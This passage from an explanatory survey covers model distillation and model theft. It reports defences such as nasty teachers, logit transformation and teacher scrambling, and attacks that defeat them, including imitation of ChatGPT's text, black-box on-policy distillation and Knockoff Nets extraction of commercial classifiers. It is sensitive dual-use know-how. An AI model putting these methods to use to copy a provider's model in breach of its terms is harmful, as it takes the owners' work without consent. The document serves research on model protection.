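High-temperature composition, or HTC, softens the teacher's scores much further than usual and mixes them with the correct label. At temperature 50, the nasty teacher from the dog example gives 0.121 to dog, 0.112 to bird and 0.099 to cat. Bird now gets only 1.1 times as much as cat, instead of 4.5 times. Averaging these scores with the label gives 0.561 for dog, 0.056 for bird and 0.050 for cat. The false resemblance to birds remains but has little influence, and the correct class again has a clear lead.

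In the other attack, a sequence of contrastive models (SCM), the copier trains a new model with the nasty objective, using the nasty teacher as the frozen reference. The copier can repeat this with each new model as the next reference, and then averages the logits of all the models, including the nasty teacher. Each model has its own false resemblances, which partly cancel in the average, while resemblances that all the models share remain. On CIFAR-100, the average had a divergence of 5.8 from the normal ResNet-18 teacher, compared with 14.6 for the nasty teacher alone.

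The table gives students' accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 teachers.

| Data set and student | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty with HTC | Nasty with SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 31.7 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.9 | 72.8 | 3.2 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 55.7 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 56.3 | 61.0 |
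| Tiny-ImageNet, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.3 | 63.5 | 23.8 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Both attacks undid the collapse, and every student in the table scored at least slightly higher than it would have with no teacher. An earlier attack, which changed the student's architecture, had raised the CIFAR-100 MobileNetV2 to only 66.9%, below its score with no teacher.

It's less clear how much of the gain came from the nasty teacher. The SCM copier trains extra models on the full set of correct labels, and someone with those labels could train an ordinary ResNet-18 and distil from that instead. The problem with HTC is that distillation at very high temperatures turns into label smoothing, a standard training technique that spreads a little of the correct label's probability equally across all the classes and often improves accuracy without a teacher. Jandial and colleagues didn't compare their students with ones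 trained by label smoothing, but when Ye and colleagues made that comparison, HTC from nasty teachers did worse in five of six tests.

The best evidence that HTC recovers real knowledge comes from a test in which the student had images but no correct labels, so everything it learned about the classes came from the nasty teacher. On CIFAR-100, a ShuffleNetV2 student reached 64.4% accuracy with ordinary distillation and 74.2% with HTC, almost matching the 74.4% reached with a normal teacher and labels.

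Jandial and colleagues also expected little protection from keeping the teacher's architecture secret, because developers often take architectures from public collections, which narrows a copier's guesses, and because distillation works between different architectures anyway. Their results support this. When the copier used a ShuffleNetV2 for the extra SCM model instead of the teacher's ResNet-18 design, a ShuffleNetV2 student still reached 72.7%, against 71.4% with no teacher. They thought returning only the top scores would be impractical for the many applications that need all of them.

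They then used a model from the SCM sequence as a stronger nasty teacher, because such models have more false peaks. On CIFAR-100, a ShuffleNetV2 student of a ResNet-50 protected this way scored 54.0%, compared with 63.2% under the original defence. The protected ResNet-50 scored 75.4%, down from 78.0% with no defence. These figures are for ordinary distillation, so they don't show how well the stronger version would resist HTC or SCM.

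### Why a top-k list biases a language model's student

An API that returns only the 20 likeliest tokens cuts its scores much as a Stingy Teacher does. Naive training on short lists had harmed Anshumann and colleagues' students because it biases what they learn. Let K be the set of listed tokens and S the total probability that the teacher gives them. The student's probabilities must sum to 1, and the loss rewards only those on listed tokens. A student that fits the list perfectly therefore ends with

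qᵢ = pᵢ / S for tokens in K, and qᵢ = 0 for all others

If the list covers 90% of the probability, a token with a true probability of 0.45 rises to 0.50. The student gives the remaining tokens no probability, although they would make up a tenth of the teacher's own text. More training on the same lists doesn't help, because it moves the student closer to these distorted probabilities.

When an API reports true log-probabilities, a copier can calculate how much probability is missing. In the three-token example from the first section, the top two probabilities are 0.867 and 0.117, which leaves 0.016 missing. The copier can assign that share to the token that came next in the training text, as Anshumann and colleagues did. A Stingy Teacher deletes logits before computing probabilities, so it would return 0.881 and 0.119. Because these sum to 1, the copier could not tell how much was missing.

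Anshumann and colleagues found a better remedy, choosing the tokens at random instead of by rank. In its simplest form, the method draws N tokens from the teacher's distribution at each position and gives each one a target equal to its share of the draws. A token with probability 0.001 turns up in about 5% of sets of 50 draws. When it does, it usually turns up once and gets a target of 0.02, so its average target over all sets is 0.001, its true probability. Every other token's target is also right on average, which removes the bias.

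But the draws have to come from the full distribution, since any token in the vocabulary might turn up. Anshumann and colleagues, who wanted to save storage, could do this because they ran the teacher themselves. A customer with a fixed list of 20 tokens can't draw one that isn't on it. Ordinary sampled text still provides unbiased draws, but only one at each position. To get more draws at the same position, the customer would have to send the same opening text again and pay each time. Cutting the scores therefore makes copying more expensive but doesn't completely hide the distribution.

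### Removing the differences within a class

Ye and colleagues tried to remove the useful information from a classifier's scores instead of disguising it. Scores help a student partly because they differ between pictures with the same label, as with Hinton's handwritten 2s. If every picture of a dog got the same scores, the student would learn little more from them than from the label. The researchers measured the variation with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

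I(X; Ŷ | Y) = average over all pictures x of KL(pₓ ‖ s_y)

Here pₓ is the probabilities the model gives for picture x, and s_y is the average of those probabilities over all pictures with the same label y. Suppose the model gives one picture of a dog 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat, and another picture of a dog 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for horse. The average is 0.8 for dog, 0.1 for cat and 0.1 for horse. Each picture's divergence from that average is 0.139, so the conditional mutual information is also 0.139. It would be zero if both pictures got the average scores.

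The training objective adds this quantity to the usual cross-entropy. Because the copier can choose any temperature, and even a different one for each class, the method penalises the quantity's highest value across a range of temperatures. For three classes examined in an ordinary ResNet-50, the quantity peaked at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4.

Ye and colleagues call a model undistillable if no student trained on its scores can beat the same student trained with label smoothing and no teacher. They tried seven copying methods on each protected model. The table gives the accuracy of the best resulting student, in per cent.

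| Teacher and student | No teacher | Stingy Teacher | Nasty Teacher | Minimised information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 to VGG-11 | 71.94 | 72.09 | 73.44 | 71.87 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 to ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65 | 72.67 | 72.83 | 72.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 to VGG-11 | 71.94 | 72.13 | 72.03 | 71.86 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 78.76 | 79.02 | 79.26 | 78.64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 63.56 | 64.12 | 64.67 | 63.28 |
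| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61 | 61.36 | 61.55 | 60.58 |

By their definition, the stingy and nasty teachers fail and the new defence succeeds in every test. But the margins are tiny. One student of a stingy teacher beat the baseline by 0.02 points, and one student of the new defence fell short by 0.03. Taking the best result from seven distillation methods also makes it easier for a student to beat the baseline by luck, so the older defences' failures are weaker evidence against them and the new defence's success is stronger evidence for it. An eighth method might still defeat the new defence.

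The protected models were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 78.7% with protection and 77.8% without it, so customers who want only the top answer lose nothing. The scores are less useful to customers who want to know how one picture differs from others in its class, because in the ideal case a clear picture of a dog and a doubtful one would get the same scores.

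The defence assumes a copier who sees the full list of probabilities and already has labelled pictures. It does not hide the model's labels, and it makes them slightly more reliable. A copier with unlabelled pictures can still buy labels from the service and train on them.

### Language-model logits

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to language models in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*. They assumed that the copier receives the logit of every token and that the student uses the teacher's tokenizer. OpenAI's API gives far less access, with a limit of 20 log-probabilities.

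Instead of retraining the teacher, the owner multiplies its logits by a matrix before returning them. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full matrix would have ten billion entries, so Fang and colleagues used a compact form:

z′ = (E + AB) z

Here z is the original list of logits and E is the identity matrix, which leaves z unchanged. A has 32 columns and B has 32 rows, so together they have only 6.4 million entries to learn. To train them, the owner runs a stand-in student and computes the direction its weights would move if it learned from the original logits, then the direction if it learned from the altered ones. Training adjusts A and B to keep the correct next token likely and to increase the angle between the two directions. The angle reached about 101 degrees, so the altered logits pushed the stand-in almost at right angles to the useful direction.

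Fang and colleagues proved that their matrix can't increase the conditional mutual information between the input and the logits, but this guarantee is weak because the information may not decrease. A matrix of this form has an inverse except in special cases, and a copier who worked out the inverse could restore the original logits exactly. In practice, the matrix protects the model by misleading the student's training, and this protection depends on keeping the matrix secret.

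The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three smaller students on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 500 harder problems from the MATH benchmark. All the students trained on worked solutions from the data sets, and some also learned from the teacher's logits by ordinary distillation.

| Test and student size | Solutions only | With original logits | With altered logits |
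|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 3 billion | 68.4 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 58.8 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| MATH, 3 billion | 49.4 | 50.8 | 44.0 |
| MATH, 1.5 billion | 31.8 | 33.2 | 29.4 |
| MATH, 0.5 billion | 20.8 | 23.4 | 18.4 |

On GSM8K, the largest student still gained more than three points from the altered logits, about two-thirds of what it gained from the originals. It also gained with each of the three other distillation methods the researchers tried. On MATH, all the students did worse with the altered logits than when trained on the solutions alone. But the defence also lowered the teacher's own score on MATH from 53.8% to 50.4%, a loss of 17 of the 500 problems. The largest student had gained at most 3.2 points from the original logits under any of the four methods, so honest customers lost slightly more accuracy than the defence could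 keep that student from gaining.

This defence does not stop a copier who trains only on the teacher's text. Fang and colleagues designed it only to prevent copying from logits. They present the protected teacher's fluent, coherent answers as an advantage over defences that alter text, but those answers are also good training data. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) had already objected that defences aimed at logit matching do not work against a copier who learns from the text. In Kim and Rush's translation experiments, students often learned more from the teacher's sentences than from its full scores, which suggests that such a copier may lose little by not using the scores.

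### Scrambled ranks in open-weight models

*Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* (2025) deals with an attacker who has the model's weights. The owner wants to publish a model that people can run but can't retrain for harmful purposes. Even if some other technique made the published weights impossible to modify, an attacker could distil the model into a new one and modify that. The owner can't prevent this by withholding scores, because the attacker can compute every logit for as many inputs as they like.

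Teacher Scrambling adds a term to the owner's training loss that scrambles the order of the logits while preserving the model's performance. The three-token teacher in the first section has logits of 4, 2 and 0, and distilling from it corrects a student that ranks the two wrong tokens in the wrong order. If scrambling changed the teacher's logits to 4, 0 and 2, distillation would teach that mistake instead. Students trained on a scrambled teacher's scores did worse than students trained with label smoothing, which the paper treats as defeating the purpose of distillation.

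However, the scrambling has to leave the model's answers useful, so an attacker can still train on those answers as text. Someone who holds the weights can do this more easily than an API customer, because they can generate as much text as their hardware allows, with no fees and no provider watching for unusual queries.

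## Open models trained on ChatGPT's text

Distorting a teacher's scores leaves its text unchanged, and in 2023 ChatGPT's users received only text, without token probabilities. OpenAI also kept the model's architecture and training data secret. But early that year Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models that outsiders could train further. Within weeks, academic teams had fine-tuned LLaMA on text from OpenAI's models for a few hundred dollars and reported results close to those of OpenAI's models.

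### Alpaca and Vicuna

Stanford released *Alpaca* in March 2023. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI sold through its API, and had it write new instructions and answer them. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

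The five student authors then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Most of the tasks were everyday ones, such as writing emails, and the team warned that the test was limited in scale and variety. Alpaca also seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital changed in 1974. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from developing competing models, which was one reason Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research.

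Vicuna followed two weeks later. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how a group from several universities trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. The group didn't need to query OpenAI for training data, and OpenAI could not have prevented this by banning suspicious accounts, because ordinary users had made the queries.

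To evaluate Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 score its answers and ChatGPT's to 80 questions, with up to ten points for each answer. Vicuna's total of 638 was 92% of ChatGPT's 693, which became a headline claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote. GPT-4 also gave generous scores to weak models. LLaMA without fine-tuning got 513 in a separate comparison with Vicuna, an average of 6.4 out of ten. LMSYS acknowledged that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics, and that GPT-4 was not a good judge of mathematics or coding.

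### Style and knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much such models had really learned. They trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their broad data set combined conversations from ShareGPT, answers from a published research collection and exchanges with public ChatGPT bots, all of it free. They also made a narrow data set for Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. They started with ten questions and answers, then repeatedly showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000 more.

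About 70 crowd workers compared the broad imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The prompts excluded coding, which the workers could not reliably judge. More imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but larger base models continued to raise them.

On tests with known answers, however, models trained on the broad data did no better than the original LLaMA, and sometimes did worse. These tests covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

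| LLaMA size | No imitation data | Broad data | Narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the narrow data closed 7 points of the larger model's 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Six thousand examples can't contain many of the facts needed for the test, so much of the gain probably came from learning to give the kind of short answers it requires. Only exact matches count as correct, which may also explain part of the loss from the broad, conversational data. Gudibande and colleagues likewise suspected a conflict between chat-style training and the benchmarks. They agreed with the view that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge.

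The imitations learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, the imitation did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One answer about reinforcement learning had the same overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT's, but its content was completely wrong, which a crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily miss. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the workers', which is a reason to doubt its scores for Vicuna too.

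The style that the imitations copied included some behavior that OpenAI had worked hard to produce. They learned to decline harmful requests much as ChatGPT did, and their output became less toxic. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a much stronger base model faced little risk from imitation, but one that had only added private fine-tuning data to a freely available model was more vulnerable. They noted that their copies had learned only by imitating finished answers, and that a copier might do better by using the original model to give feedback.

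### Feedback on the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation gives a student feedback of this kind, but the usual method needs log-probabilities that closed models don't provide. Since 2025, several teams have found alternative methods that need only the teacher's text.

A copier can make up for the withheld information by using a discriminator to score the student's answers, as in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. *SODA* replaces the discriminator with a single set of answers that the student writes before any training. The copier pairs each one with GPT-5-Chat's answer to the same prompt and trains the student to prefer GPT-5-Chat's. Training a 7-billion-parameter student this way took about 4 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 40 for the discriminator method.

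Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, had the teacher mark the student's work. For each problem, GPT-5.2-chat reads four of its own answers and eight from the student, and writes a list of between four and twelve yes-or-no criteria with weights. It then checks each of the student's attempts, and the reward is

r = Σₖ wₖvₖ / Σₖ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not. On one number-theory problem, a partly correct attempt met criteria worth 17 of 22 points and got 0.77. Another attempt, which guessed the answer and invented a derivation, got 5 of 22, or 0.23. Training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The whole process cost about $1,500 in API fees.

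A copier can also get token-by-token scores from the student itself. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the student tries a problem, then a frozen copy of the student reads the teacher's answer and scores each token of the attempt. If the attempt failed, training puts the largest penalties on the tokens that became less likely once the copy had seen the teacher's answer. The copier needs a way to check final answers, but not the teacher's log-probabilities or tokenizer.

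For tasks on websites, *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* uses GPT-5.5 to find the first mistake in a student model's failed attempt and rewrite the reasoning and actions from that point on.

In the table, the chat scores are GPT-4o's ratings, on a scale where 50 means equal to GPT-4o. The other scores are percentages of problems solved or tasks completed. Dashes mark missing comparisons.

| Feedback | Teacher | Student | Test | Student before | Plain imitation | With feedback | Teacher's score |
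|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | GPT-5-Chat | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Chat | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| Student's early answers | GPT-5-Chat | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Chat | 46.9 | 49.7 | 51.8 | 51.7 |
| Marking criteria | GPT-5.2-chat | Qwen3, 4 billion, reasoning off | 2024 AIME mathematics contest | 24.2 | – | 65.0 | 80.8 |
| Student's own scoring | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3, 4 billion, reasoning on | Three mathematics contests | 59.2 | 57.2 | 61.9 | – |
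| Edited failures | GPT-5.5 | Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | Simulated websites | 1.0 | 29.8 | 41.1 | 70.9 |

The results in the first two rows come from the kind of test that misled people in 2023. When Hong and colleagues tried the discriminator method on mathematics, it raised the same Qwen3 student's AIME score only from 24.2 to 27.5. They suggested that a discriminator can easily recognise the work of a student far behind its teacher, so the discriminator's scores are of little use in judging which of the student's attempts is better.

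Much of the ability behind the rise from 24.2 to 65.0 was already in the student. With its reasoning mode on, the same Qwen3 model scored 70.4 before the training and 75.4 after it. Not all of the improvement depended on the teacher's solutions, since the student reached 60.8 when trained with criteria that GPT-5.2-chat wrote from the problem alone. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, marking raised the student's score only from 35.7 to 36.5, far below the teacher's 78.7. Feedback evidently helped a small model much more with solving problems than with specialist science, which is close to the pattern that Gudibande and colleagues found.

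Chen and colleagues also found that imitating the form of a model's answers can reduce a student's ability. GPT-5.6 Luna returned only its final answers, which averaged 247 tokens. Students that imitated them learned to write short answers too, and three of the four did worse than before. The smallest student's score fell from 10.8% to 2.8%. Using the students' own scoring avoided this problem and improved all four, but only by 1.7 to 4.2 points.

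The web experiment most clearly separates the effect of a teacher's style from the effect of its decisions. The student completed 33.0% of tasks when GPT-5.5 wrote corrections in its own style, and 41.1% when GPT-5.5 followed examples of the student's writing. The student benefited from the teacher's choice of what to do next but had trouble with the teacher's wording. Even so, it completed little more than half as many tasks as GPT-5.5, and the students completed less than 8% of tasks on live websites.

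### What limited the copies

None of these copiers had the teacher's log-probabilities. To see how much that information would have helped, Hong and colleagues used an open-weight teacher, whose log-probabilities they could read, and averaged a 4-billion-parameter student's results over four mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6 |
| Imitating the teacher's text | 17.3 |
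| On-policy, with the teacher's log-probabilities | 32.8 |
| On-policy, with the teacher's marking | 45.9 |

On this evidence, a copier who only imitates finished text would lose a lot without the log-probabilities, but one who pays the teacher model to mark attempts would lose nothing. Log-probabilities reward an attempt for resembling what the teacher model would have written, whether or not it is correct. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, they favoured the correct one only about 35% of the time, while the marking did so about 90% of the time. Marking is also harder to withhold, because it arrives as ordinary text and a provider that refused to assess answers would also turn away teachers and programmers who want their work checked. Returning only text also affects honest customers, who can no longer see the probability the model assigned to each word.

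In 2023, the student's starting ability mattered more than the missing scores, and it still matters. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) trained two Qwen3 models on GPT-5.6 Luna's visible actions, such as commands and API calls, and left the reasoning part of each training example empty. With reasoning switched on for the test, the students reasoned in their own way but acted more like the teacher. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

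| Model | AppWorld, before | AppWorld, after | SWE-bench, before | SWE-bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 7.3 | 35.1 | 2.7 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 11.5 | 44.4 | 5.8 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.3 | – | 88.2 | – |

These students had learned something more useful than style, since a confident tone alone can't complete a task. The AppWorld result also required little data, only the teacher's actions from three runs of each of 90 training tasks. The 2023 conclusion that students copy style more than ability is therefore too general today. However, both students remained far behind GPT-5.6 Luna, and the larger student still did better than the smaller one.

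These results differ from those of 2023 partly because of what the training data covered. Kopiczko and colleagues trained a separate student for each kind of task, much as Gudibande and colleagues had done with their narrow set. It is easier to collect examples of a single skill than of everything a chatbot can do. The broad data set of 2023 was about a thousandth the size of the pre-training data, and Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT from a weak base model would require much closer to the full amount.

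Imitation was also limited when the training text left out the reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 0.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K before training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers. Training on worked solutions from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models raised this to between 52% and 55%. The starting score below 1% suggests that the model also had trouble answering in the required form, which would exaggerate the gain. The benefit of worked solutions was much smaller on the harder MATH problems, where the model scored between 12% and 16% with them and 11% with answers alone.

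Providers now hide much of their models' reasoning, but imitators can partly replace it. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a model that takes a visible answer and generates reasoning that could have led to it. A student model trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's answers with this generated reasoning added scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K and 6.4 points higher on a 500-problem MATH test than one trained on the answers alone.

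## GPT-4's undisclosed architecture

The teams that imitated ChatGPT in early 2023 did not know how OpenAI had built it, and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) covers the model's exam results at length and its construction in a few sentences. GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using public and licensed data, then fine-tuned it with human feedback. The company withheld the rest of the architecture, including the model's size, along with the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the data set and the training method.

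The report's main scientific result was presented in a way that protected these secrets. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the computation used in training and c is the loss that no amount of computation removes. The published graph measures computation as a fraction of GPT-4's own. Readers can see that the prediction was accurate, but not how much computation GPT-4 took.

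OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding GPT-4's architecture, competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told James Vincent of The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, though he expected that to change (*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop, and many other companies wanted to do the same. Neither he nor GPT-4's technical report mentioned customers who train models on GPT-4's answers. OpenAI aimed the secrecy at rivals who might build a similar model themselves, so any protection against distillation was a side effect.

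OpenAI has not returned to the openness it showed with GPT-3, which it described in a long research paper. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) finds that the documentation for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 models is scattered across system cards (reports on a model's tests and risks), launch posts and product pages. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used that phrase about the company's position on openness. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 named the general design, a sparse mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, but gave no parameter count. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen and Kimi have to disclose the architecture, because nobody can run the weights without it.

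### Which copying methods need the design

Knowledge of the teacher's design is useful for some ways of copying a model and irrelevant to others.

| Method | Design knowledge it uses | What the teacher must also supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matching internal layers | Layer structure and sizes | Hidden states |
| Computing the exact weights | Number and width of layers | Precise numerical outputs, or billions of labels |
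| Matching token probabilities | Tokenizer | Log-probabilities |
| Starting from the same base model | Identity of the base | Labels or text |
| Training a different model on answers | None | Labels or text |

In the first three rows, the copier also needs something that a text-only API doesn't return. Someone who knew every detail of GPT-4's layers still couldn't match its hidden states without seeing them. For these methods, hiding the architecture mostly duplicates the protection that censoring outputs already gives. Computing weights from labels alone is an exception, but Ito and colleagues needed billions of queries even for very small networks.

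Keeping the tokenizer secret adds even less protection, because cross-tokenizer methods don't require the student and teacher to share one. In *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024) sort each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and compare them rank by rank. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 and the student's are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the total difference is 0.167 + 0.083 + 0.084 = 0.334. This teaches the student how certain the teacher was, but not which words the teacher was choosing between.

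*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the same stretch of text. Suppose the teacher has a single token for "butterfly" and gives it a probability of 0.12. The student needs two tokens, "butter" with probability 0.3 and then "fly" with probability 0.5, which multiply to 0.15 for the whole word. Training moves the student's 0.15 towards 0.12. A provider can block both methods by returning only text, whether or not it hides its tokenizer. OpenAI published GPT-4's tokenizer, which lets customers count the tokens they pay for.

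A method can also work with any design and still need more than an API returns. Braun, Mundt and Kersting (2024), in *Deep Classifier Mimicry without Data Access*, describe one called CAKE, for a copier who has no training pictures. It starts with pictures of random noise and assigns each one a class. It then adjusts the pixels step by step, using the teacher's gradients, which indicate how a small change to each pixel would change the output. For two pictures i and j with different classes, one part of the loss is

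‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖²

where f(x) is the teacher's list of logits for picture x. Reducing this quantity pulls the two pictures towards the boundary between their classes, and a student trained on many such pairs learns where the boundary lies. Another part of the loss keeps neighbouring pixels similar. In one test on CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy was 15.6% when the pictures were made only to look like their assigned class to the teacher, and 71.0% with all the parts of the method. CAKE uses nothing from inside the teacher except the gradient at the input. But an ordinary API doesn't return gradients, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that CAKE can't attack one.

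### Copies built on a different design

The strongest evidence that someone can copy a model without knowing its architecture comes from image classifiers. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) observed that companies keep a model's exact architecture confidential to protect its value. They assumed a copier who doesn't know the architecture, the training data, or what the classes mean. The copier sends the service many unrelated pictures and trains a ready-made network on the probabilities the service returns.

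The researchers first used the same design, ResNet-34, for the original and the copy. They sent the original 60,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of everyday images. For a classifier of 256 kinds of object, the copy reached 75.4% accuracy, against the original's 78.8%. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the copy reached 68.0% against 76.5%, even though only about 1% of those species were among ImageNet's categories.

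*Knockoff Nets* then varied the copy's design against two originals, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, which belongs to an older family of networks. It reports that each design copied the other about as well as it copied its own kind. The copy's capacity mattered more, with AlexNet, a small early network, making the worst copies and the largest networks making the best. A copier who doesn't know the original's design can therefore do well by choosing a large network.

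In the most realistic test, the researchers copied a commercial service that describes faces without knowing its design. They spent $30 on queries, and their copies were 76% to 82% as accurate as the service on test pictures that the service had labelled and the researchers had checked. A ResNet-34 copy did about as well as one that used the much deeper ResNet-101.

A later study found a larger effect from matching designs. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack on classifiers of traffic signs and of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Some of the original models were ResNet-34s pretrained on ImageNet, and others were small networks designed for the task and trained from scratch. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

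| Original | Original's accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG-16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 90.1 |
| Traffic signs, five-layer network | 91.5 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6 | 88.2 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10, nine-layer network | 84.5 | 61.4 | 64.7 |

Copiers gained about five points by using the same design as the ResNet-34 originals. VGG-16 did slightly better than ResNet-34 at copying the small networks, so the gain was not simply due to VGG-16 being a weaker student. But the matched copies, like the originals, started from a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, so the gain may have come from similar starting weights instead of the design.

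The copies of the small networks were much poorer, but it is unclear whether a copier who knew the architecture would have done any better. Atli and colleagues list a difference in architecture among the things that weaken the attack. However, the original networks also lacked pretraining and were trained with a different algorithm, and the researchers didn't test a copy with the same five or nine layers as the original.

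Withholding scores had a less predictable effect than hiding the design. In a separate comparison by Atli and colleagues, returning only labels lowered the copy's accuracy from 92.4% to only 91.6% for traffic signs, but from 71.1% to 53.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 54.8% to 18.0% for birds. They suggested that a label leaves out more information when there are many classes. The choice of queries could matter even more. When the copier sent retina images to classifiers trained on other subjects, the copies' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%.

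A copier may need to know the teacher's architecture yet be free to choose the student's. DeepInversion, which Braun and colleagues compared with CAKE, reconstructs training images from statistics stored in a particular type of layer, so the copier needs access to such layers in the teacher. With a VGG-11 teacher that scored 92.3% on CIFAR-10, a VGG-11 student reached 84.2% and a ResNet-18 student 83.8%. An improved version of the method raised these scores to 90.8% and 90.7%. ResNet-18 is usually the more accurate network, which may have hidden a small loss of accuracy from using a different architecture from the teacher's.

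CAKE's own results depended more on how teacher and student types were paired. Braun and colleagues trained four types of network of similar size on handwritten digits and tried every pairing of teacher and student. Students of the same type as their teacher did consistently well. Students of other types generally did poorly with a ResNet teacher, and vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, did poorly as students unless the teacher was also a vision transformer. Knowing the teacher's type would help here, but an imitator could manage without it by using a ResNet student, which gave stable results with every type of teacher.

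Research on model theft now assumes that the copier doesn't know the model's architecture. *D-ADD* (2025) defines black-box model stealing as copying a model's function without knowing its weights, architecture or training data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two extraction attacks.

### Sharing a base model

The fourth method in the table is the one that secrecy could hinder but output censorship doesn't. Many companies sell a service built on a public model that they have fine-tuned with their own data. A copier who knows which public model a company used can download it and start where the company did, and then needs only the service's ordinary answers.

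Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in *Thieves on Sesame Street!* They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google had released to the public, for tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions about a passage. They then copied the resulting models, starting again from BERT. Querying a model with strings of random words was enough to train a useful copy, and for a few hundred dollars they could get one only slightly worse than the original.

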